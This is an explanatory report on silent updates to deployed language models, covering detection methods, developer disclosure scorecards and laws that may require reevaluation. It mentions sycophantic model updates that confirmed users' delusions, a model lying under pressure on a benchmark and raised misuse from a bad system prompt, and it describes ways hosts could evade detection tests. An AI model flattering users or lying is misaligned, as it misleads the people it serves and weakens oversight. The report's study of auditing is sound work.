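The same instruction can change some models' behavior much more than others'. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable personas to 13 open models and found that some became much more sycophantic, while others barely changed or became less sycophantic. Grok's revived instructions might likewise have caused less harm in another model. A company that has tested a prompt on one version of its model may need to test it again on the next.

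### From the laboratory to a product update

Most of these experiments differ from a product update in important ways. Many use models with about 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Fine-tuning seems to damage small models' knowledge more easily, which would exaggerate the danger, but emergent misalignment is stronger in larger models, so tests on small ones could understate it.

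The experiments also use stronger interventions than ordinary updates do. In Betley's main experiment, every training example contained a security hole. In later work the team cites, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples were insecure. No company would knowingly train a chatbot on data like that, but a flawed reward could push a model in a bad direction even if no one wrote a bad example.

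Ibrahim's experiment is closer to what companies do when they adjust a model's personality, but the researchers say it could understate or overstate the effect. Companion apps may train on far more emotional conversations than the experiment did, which could make the effect larger. It could also be smaller in practice, because large developers have more sophisticated training and people may seldom combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. OpenAI's unpublished tests found no rise in sycophancy in the warmer GPT-5, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

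The *FIGS* results are the best evidence here about products because they come from models that people now use. But the researchers built each scenario twice and, where they could, kept a version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models tested, had failed. The failure rates are therefore higher than ordinary users would see, and the comparison between prompts is more informative than the rates themselves.

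This evidence shows that changing a model's tone or instructions can affect its safety, but not how often real updates do so. OpenAI has published before-and-after scores for too few updates to estimate that.

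## Can outsiders tell whether the model being served is the one that was evaluated?

Outsiders can test the models themselves or check whether the developers' documents tie a published safety score to the version customers use. Behavioral tests are now cheap and sensitive enough to show that many models have changed, but showing that a model is the one described in the system card is much harder. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found none that lets an outsider confirm this match.

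### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known early test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*).

| Task | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Tells prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should decline | 21.0% | 5.0% |
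| Answers the same questions when a jailbreak is added | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answers US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. Many readers had taken its decline in mathematics and coding as proof that OpenAI had made it worse.

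In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the study had found a change in behavior but no loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is not repeated. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model displays. For example, the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which made the code fail when a program ran it unedited. Without the marks, more of the June code was correct.

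The mathematics result had a different flaw. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They concluded that both were guessing.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the table gives the revised figures. These support the criticism of the June version, which called nearly 99 percent of the numbers composite and so got about half right. They only partly support it for the March version, which scored 84 percent, because a model that always answered "prime" would have scored about 50. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites in their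 range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version seems to have recognized the easy composites and mistaken the hard ones for primes.

A system card's refusal scores measure behavior, so they can go out of date when the model's behavior changes, even if its capabilities don't. The June version answered far fewer sensitive questions under a jailbreak than the March version, so any March score for that behavior would have been wrong by June.

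OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, and the researchers called each one by name, so the study did not uncover a hidden swap. Later papers sometimes miss this. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, says that the fall in working code happened "without any version change". At the time, Willison (2023) suspected that users were mostly noticing old flaws as the novelty wore off, but thought that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here".

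### Comparing two batches of answers

Benchmarks are an expensive way to watch for changes. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks can also miss changes, because many of a model's answers can change while its average score barely moves. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points between March and June, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after its weights were compressed by quantization. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 78.2 to 77.8 percent, which an auditor could easily take for noise.

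Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording of the answers instead of marking them right or wrong.

1. The auditor picks about 25 prompts and sends each one roughly ten times to a trusted copy of the model and ten times to the API under test. Each answer runs to at most 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. For every two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token.
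3. The program averages these counts for pairs of trusted answers (*A*), pairs of API answers (*B*) and mixed pairs (*C*), and calculates *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
4. It shuffles the answers between the two batches many times and repeats the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trusted answers share 12 tokens on average, and so do two API answers. If the API runs the same model, a mixed pair should also share about 12, so the result should be about 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If mixed pairs share only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Shuffling the answers between the two groups shows how often chance alone would produce a figure that large.

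The test's median detection rate was 77.4 percent on models that the researchers had quantized (stored with fewer bits per number) or watermarked (given a hidden pattern in their word choice). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was weak at detecting the mildest quantization, from 32 bits per number to 16.

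In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a particular model. Nine companies were hosting four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers had a trusted copy for comparison. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as faithful, and 11 endpoints still failed. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one of them was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclose the connection and say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publishing.

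A company can fail a test without having cheated. A host may have set a decoding parameter wrongly, and Cai and colleagues point out that different serving software can make copies of the same model look different.

A dishonest host could also evade the test. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original. When one in five answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest host. The test also did poorly on smaller models, even when every answer came from the quantized model. The higher figure from Gao and colleagues includes cruder changes, such as watermarks, which may account for part of the difference.

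A larger difficulty for anyone checking a system card is getting a trusted copy of the evaluated model to compare with the one being served. Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-6 Astra. An auditor can collect answers on launch day and compare later answers with them, but this only shows whether the model has changed since launch. The auditor has to take OpenAI's word that the launch model was the one it tested.

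### Tracking the probabilities behind a single token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes using token probabilities, which a text answer leaves out. Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few, and fine-tuning or quantizing a model usually shifts all of them a little.

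The researchers send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because servers process requests in batches and the batch affects the rounding. So the researchers repeat the request several times, average the log probability of each token, and do the same at a later date. Their measure of change is

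*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose the averages for two tokens move from −0.20 and −1.90 to −0.35 and −1.60. Then *S* = (0.15 + 0.30)/2 = 0.225. Shuffling the two batches, as in the comparison of answers, shows whether that is more than the usual variation.

They tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models and scored it by AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Tracking scored 0.915, a mathematics benchmark 0.878 and the output comparison of Gao and colleagues 0.670. Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with tracking and $146 with the output comparison. All three methods had difficulty detecting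 LoRA, a common light form of fine-tuning that changed the weights hundreds to thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The team checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies, 34 of them in models with open weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, told the researchers that they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The hosts have not confirmed any of the suspected changes, but the team used a strict threshold, counting a change only when *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

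The team found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is some evidence that OpenAI does not change its dated snapshots. They detected a change in GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The study monitored only APIs, so neither result covers ChatGPT.

A company can easily defeat the method by not returning log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A company could also recognize the "x" prompt and send it to an unchanged copy of the model. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocks one-token requests. It did not apply the rule to its own API.

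Prompting with a single letter also reveals little about the other parts of a deployed system. A new filter for sexual content, or a new rule on where to send messages from people in distress, would probably not change the response to "x".

### Prompts on which two answers tie

The same group's newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely.

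The method depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature *τ*, the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*), where *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for it. If two tokens tie for the highest score, they are equally likely at any temperature. If an update then raises one of the scores by 0.01, that token becomes only about 1 percent more likely than the other at a temperature of 1. At 0.001, it becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely, and the other token almost never appears. Sampling tied tokens at very low temperature therefore exposes changes that would be invisible in ordinary use.

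1. The auditor sends many short random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce different first tokens.
2. The auditor sends each of five such prompts 50 times and records how often each token appears.
3. At each later check, the auditor sends each prompt three times. If a prompt that used to split between two tokens now always gives the same one, the model has probably changed.

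Three samples from a single prompt would be too few. When two tokens are tied, all three samples match by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best alternative that reads only text, a version of the output comparison, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Tracking probabilities is still cheaper where a provider allows it, but the new method works at more companies. The researchers found border inputs on 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they tried, but they tried only cheap endpoints, which leaves out most of the leading commercial models.

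Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters, so applications that customers had built and tested on the smaller model were now running on a different one. A customer who never read the changelog could still have detected the change with the researchers' test.

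### Models bought through a reseller

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which can save money by quietly passing requests to a cheaper model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models got their own parameter count or precision right less than 5 percent of the time, and many said they were Llama when a system prompt told them so. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method of Gao and colleagues to test unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on two benchmarks.

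Each language model favors certain numbers when asked to choose one at random, and a newer test uses this to tell models apart. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five simple multiple-choice questions of this kind to a reseller, 50 times each, and compare the pattern of choices with the official API's. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. When they had already recorded other models' patterns, they could also estimate which model a dishonest reseller had substituted, and for what share of requests.

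A reseller that runs the right model but adds its own system prompt can fail the test. This is a false alarm for a customer worried about fraud, but it may be a useful warning for one relying on a system card, since the developer's safety scores may not apply with the reseller's prompt.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing batches of answers | Text answers, and a trusted copy or an earlier batch | $146 a year | Misses subtle changes in a minority of answers |
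| Tracking log probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year | Providers can withhold them |
| Watching ties | Text answers at very low temperature | $2.20 a year | About a fifth of cheap endpoints had no usable prompts |
| Comparing choices with the official API | Access to both APIs | Under 5 cents an audit | Cannot show whether the official model has changed |

The annual costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

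### The Claude faults of 2025

Companies can also change a model's behavior without meaning to. In 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem on three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. Chishti and colleagues report that one bug sent some requests to the wrong place and another put stray foreign characters in some answers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude Code faults of 2026 were separate and came from deliberate changes to settings and prompts.

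Outside tests probably would not have done better. Cai and colleagues found that Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities in March 2025, which rules out tracking them. Comparing answers might have caught the stray characters but could have missed subtler damage to 16 percent of requests, since the test failed to detect a similar one-in-five mixture in their experiment. Customers would have seen the same model name throughout, and Anthropic's system card would still have described the model it had released, because the change was in the systems that ran it.

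Chishti and colleagues advise customers to test what their own application needs. A company that uses a model to write database code could require at least 95 percent of the code to pass its tests and every reply to be in the right format, and hold back any new version that falls short. In their small trial, code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for one task passed every test one day and failed one the next day. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without saying so. But their other prompts also passed on some runs and failed on others, so ordinary randomness is at least as likely an explanation.

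### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Behavioral tests can't show whether a model was ever the one described in the system card. Only the developer's records can show that. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to assess what each of nine developers publishes, such as whether customers can pin a specific version, how much notice the developer gives before retiring one, and whether its safety results name the version tested. Four more questions cover seven hosts that run other companies' models.

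The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent. OpenAI scored the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. The totals combine important questions with minor ones, so the answers to individual questions are more useful.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
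|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to fix one snapshot | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |
| A way to verify that the running model is the evaluated one | 0 |

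Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they don't connect each result to a specific version. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection the chain of custody. It requires that the evaluation name a unique version, that customers can still call that version, and that the developer describe its tests well enough for others to repeat them.

One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score them independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The paper is also inconsistent about how many developers describe behavior changes in existing models, giving the number as four in words and three in the label beside it. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting them. But the zeros cover only what the public can see, and a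 developer may well keep exact internal records of which version it tested.

Anthropic is the only developer that identifies the snapshot it evaluated, though its disclosure only partly answers the question. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model customers use.

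### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

Outsiders may be unable to match a served model to the evaluated one even when the developer publishes a lot. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants, but it doesn't connect the name gpt-5-thinking to the dated snapshot in the API. An auditor checking one of that model's scores could only guess that the snapshot is the same model and send it test questions. Each reply includes a model name, but OpenAI supplies that name, and nothing else confirms which weights, system prompt or classifiers produced the reply.

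The auditor would also need to know what counted as a safe answer in the original tests. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service and aren't linked to model versions, so the auditor can't tell which revision was in force at the time. If the new score were lower than the published one, the auditor couldn't tell whether the cause was a different model, policy or grader.

Seven of the nine developers, including OpenAI, run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. An auditor testing ChatGPT would therefore not even know which snapshot they were testing.

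Since May 2024, developers have been able to access models from the Chinese company DeepSeek under the name "deepseek-chat". Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months, so an undated safety result for "deepseek-chat" could be for any of them.

DeepSeek did record these releases in its changelog, so a researcher who kept dated notes could work out which version had produced a result. But it scored zero on all seven of the scorecard's questions about connecting safety evaluations to versions. One of those questions was whether it publishes numerical safety results, so customers who knew the model had changed still had no scores to compare.

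Google warns customers that its self-updating Gemini aliases switch to each new stable version, as Abraham and Bucknall note. Aliases are less of a problem when the developer publishes what each one points to, but only two of the nine developers do.

The same name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Azure adds content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a filtered answer on Azure is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. An auditor repeating an old evaluation of Haiku that summer could have used Amazon's service but not Anthropic's API.

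### Hashes and sealed hardware

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already provides most of what is missing. It identifies every deployment by a content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. An evaluator can record the hash of the version it tested, and a customer who later sees the same hash can conclude that the files are identical. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so the customer can rerun the evaluation.

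A developer of closed models could publish hashes too, since a hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. It would need one for each part that affects the answers, because a hash of the weights would not change when somebody rewrote the system prompt. The hash of Grok's weights would have been the same before and after the July 2025 incident. Customers would also have to trust that the server was running the files the hashes identified.

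Cai and colleagues propose closing that last gap with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can attest to the code and weights they have loaded. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection cut total output by less than 3 percent and lengthened the wait for the first token by about 16 percent. That slowdown looks acceptable, but the experiment didn't cover models that need many processors. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company. The company would have to agree to take part, publish the hashes of its models, and use serving software that outsiders can inspect.

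Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would not require special hardware. But one system takes several minutes to generate such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

### Terms that restrict testing

Auditors may also need a company's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine developers restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", and Together AI, one of the hosts, has a similar ban. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their models to compete with them.

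A university researcher who checks refusal rates is not building a rival product, and a company would look bad if it closed that person's account. But companies do enforce clauses against building rival products on one another. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press accounts listed benchmarking among the reasons. Competitors may have the money and motive to test a model thoroughly, so blocking them excludes some of the most capable testers along with those who want to copy the product. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

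According to the scorecard, only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 allow benchmarking, and all three ranked fifth or lower. The developers that publish the most about their models have terms that make it riskier for outsiders to check the published results.

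## When do laws and company policies require a new evaluation?

Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed, but only its developer can repeat the full set of safety tests. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules that can apply to a model after launch, and the largest developers have published their own policies. Most of these rules concern mass harm, such as help with a biological weapon. A company can usually make its chatbot more flattering, or rewrite its instructions, without triggering any of these rules. The European rules come closest to covering such changes.

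| Law | What sets off a new duty | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | January 1, 2028, for safety frameworks and audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
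| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Reason to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card can serve as the report.

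The legislature did not define "substantially modified". The safety framework that a large developer must publish has to explain how the developer decides "when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore both sets the standard and applies it. If it concludes that an update is not substantial, it has no duty to tell anyone that it considered the question.

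SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The duty to test comes from the company's own framework, which the company must follow or risk a penalty. Under SB 53, a company therefore has to reassess its models after every round of training only if its framework promises that.

The assessments also cover only catastrophic risk, which the legislature defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The mental health crises among ChatGPT users in 2025 would not qualify, however many there were, because they happened in separate conversations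 and involved none of these acts.

The duty to report critical safety incidents has similar limits. It covers unauthorized changes to a model's weights that result in death or injury, so it would not have covered the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

Post-training counts toward the compute threshold. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 0.3 × 10²⁵ for each later update. The second update brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶, so a model that was exempt at launch becomes a frontier model. Editing a system prompt can't have this effect, because it involves no training.

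A prompt edit probably doesn't create a modified model under SB 53. The legislature describes a model as a system that infers outputs from the input it receives, and a system prompt is part of that input. A developer could choose to count major prompt changes in its framework, but the law doesn't require it to.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Like that law, the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the phrase "substantially modified" and lets the developer decide what qualifies.

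California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A vague sentence about reviewing significant changes might satisfy California's law but would be harder to defend under New York's.

New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and to consider further publication requirements. That office could define a substantial modification without a new law. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions in SB 53, but "substantially modified" is not one of them.

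The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, copies the same wording and adds an annual independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. For the first time, someone outside the company could check whether it applied its test of "substantially modified" honestly, although the company would still write that test. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 7, 2026.

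A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt a model if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks of critical harm from one it had already evaluated. This would avoid a great deal of repeated testing, but the developer would make this judgment before testing, and OpenAI did not foresee what its April 2025 update would do.

### The European Code of Practice

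The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies can meet the duties by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted.

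Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must write a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined", for example because the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially". Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are the tools and access it has.

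For a planned update, the process runs as follows.

1. The company considers whether the update will materially change the model, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
2. If the change would undermine its reasons for accepting the risks, it repeats the full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It can reuse earlier work that still applies.
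3. It finishes both the assessment and the updated report before it releases the change.
4. It gives the report to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update, with a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why.

Companies must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed in any of the three respects, if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if they will release a more capable one within a month.

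Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify. These points may depend on elapsed time, training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model.

The Code and the state laws differ on when companies must reevaluate a model and what they must make public. California makes companies publish a report but lets them decide which updates require one. The EU sets out when to reassess a model, but the report goes to a regulator, and users may never see it.

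The Code also covers more of the deployed system than the state laws do. The Model Report must include the system prompt, and the company must consider other software that might affect the risks. But the chapter applies to models, not AI systems, and an outdated prompt isn't by itself a reason to update the report. A company could change its chatbot's instructions every week without updating the report, as long as its explanation of the systemic risks still held.

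The Commission has also published guidelines under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and misses many changes made elsewhere in the system. Compute is a poor measure of behavioral change even for fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 training examples, which would have used a tiny fraction of the model's original training compute.

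### Company policies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had earlier drafted a template that draws on both sets of rules. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promises less on updates than the Code calls for.

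| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a change that calls for a new report | Capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially | Capabilities change materially through further post-training |
| Every six months | Send an updated report, with exceptions | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
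| Lighter tests | Companies "will" run them throughout the model's life | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

OpenAI's omission of the word "propensities" matters because the GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed what the model tended to do far more than what it could do. OpenAI's list of examples is not complete, and a company that has signed the Code is still bound by its terms even if it paraphrases them. But the framework is the public's best evidence of how OpenAI interprets its duties, and in it OpenAI mentions capabilities where the Code also covers behavior.

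OpenAI promises to update reports only for models subject to the EU act. Its framework doesn't explain how OpenAI decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", although California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe this. The closest it comes is a list of occasions for lighter tests, which includes "the release of an updated model". OpenAI may regard this list as meeting the requirement, but it doesn't commit to running the tests or link them to the phrase "substantially modified".

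OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, as revised on April 15, 2025, covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covered major changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights. The revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Ten days later, OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

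Two other companies have set numerical triggers for new evaluations. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised a full reassessment when automated tests in risky fields showed progress equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms. It also promised a reassessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind, in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten their policies.

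A trigger based on accumulated fine-tuning can catch a series of small updates, none of which would count as significant by itself. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in a year would probably have triggered at least one reassessment under either company's rule. But the reassessment would have tested for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, so a more flattering model could have passed it easily.

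xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 includes a limit on a behavior. Its models must lie less than half the time on MASK, the test of lying under pressure that appears in its model cards. Grok 4, at 0.43, met this rather generous standard.

### The rules applied to four changes

Most of the rules were not in force when OpenAI and xAI made the changes below. The table also gives a judgment on whether the rules' wording would have required a new assessment or report.

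| Change | State laws | EU Code | Company's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not in force. Unclear, and no test for sycophancy in any case | Not in force. Possibly | In force. No |
| Grok's revived instructions, July 2025 | Not in force. Probably not | Not in force. Possibly, but only afterward | Draft only |
| Warmer GPT-5, August 2025 | Not in force. Unclear | In force but not yet enforceable. Possibly | In force. Probably not |
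| GPT-5.2 Instant's personality prompt, January 2026 | In force in California. Probably not | In force but not yet enforceable. Possibly | In force. Probably not |

The GPT-4o update fits the Code's example of further post-training that changes a model's propensities. If OpenAI had known how far the model's behavior had moved, it would have had to ask whether its explanation of the systemic risks still held. It could have answered that flattery is not a systemic risk, though the drafters tell companies to look for risks beyond a fixed list, and a widely used chatbot that confirms some users' delusions could plausibly count as one. Nobody has settled whether it does, and a company under pressure to release would probably decide that it doesn't.

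It is also doubtful whether OpenAI had "reasonable grounds to believe" that anything was wrong, given its good test results. But a regulator could argue that the Model Behavior team's objections, if employees remember them correctly, were enough reason to investigate before release.

xAI did not mean to revive Grok's old instructions. The Code requires an assessment before release only for deliberate changes. For other changes, it gives the company a reasonable time to do the assessment after becoming aware of the problem. xAI had removed the instructions within a day, so the rule would at best have produced a better record of what happened.

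OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the EU duties began, so it was a new model under the act. On August 15, OpenAI made the model warmer. It might have argued that its sycophancy tests showed no material change in behavior, but the same model did badly on a mental health test that OpenAI built later.

The January 2026 prompt is the only one of the four changes made after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published no safety results with it, which was probably legal because a more conversational tone has no obvious bearing on weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI also announced the change the same day, which the law doesn't seem to have required.

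### Whether capability triggers miss changes of personality

The four cases largely support the view that triggers tied to dangerous capabilities miss changes in a model's personality. The state laws would not have required sycophancy or mental health scores in any of them. The Code is a partial exception because it names propensities, but a company must still connect the change to a systemic risk.

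However, a company may test for more than the risk that triggered its review. OpenAI's system cards for major releases cover tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and delusions, none of which SB 53 requires. A company that reopens its safety review because a model has become better at hacking will probably repeat these tests. Narrow triggers can therefore lead a company to find a personality fault that appears alongside a jump in capability. This is less likely for updates between numbered models, which include three of the four changes in the table.

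Personality and severe risk are also less separate than the rules imply. In xAI's audit, a bad system prompt nearly doubled Grok 4.20's rate of misuse without changing the model's abilities. If a company rewrote its system prompt and accidentally weakened refusals in the same way, the model would be more willing to help an attacker, but a trigger based on new capabilities would not require a new evaluation. This is a better argument against capability triggers than sycophancy is, because it applies to the risks they are meant to control.

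OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation concerns influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway the public, not flattery. OpenAI calls its work in this area "exploratory", sets no risk tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than tests before release. Monitoring worked for o4-mini, but the clearest warning about GPT-4o came from its users.

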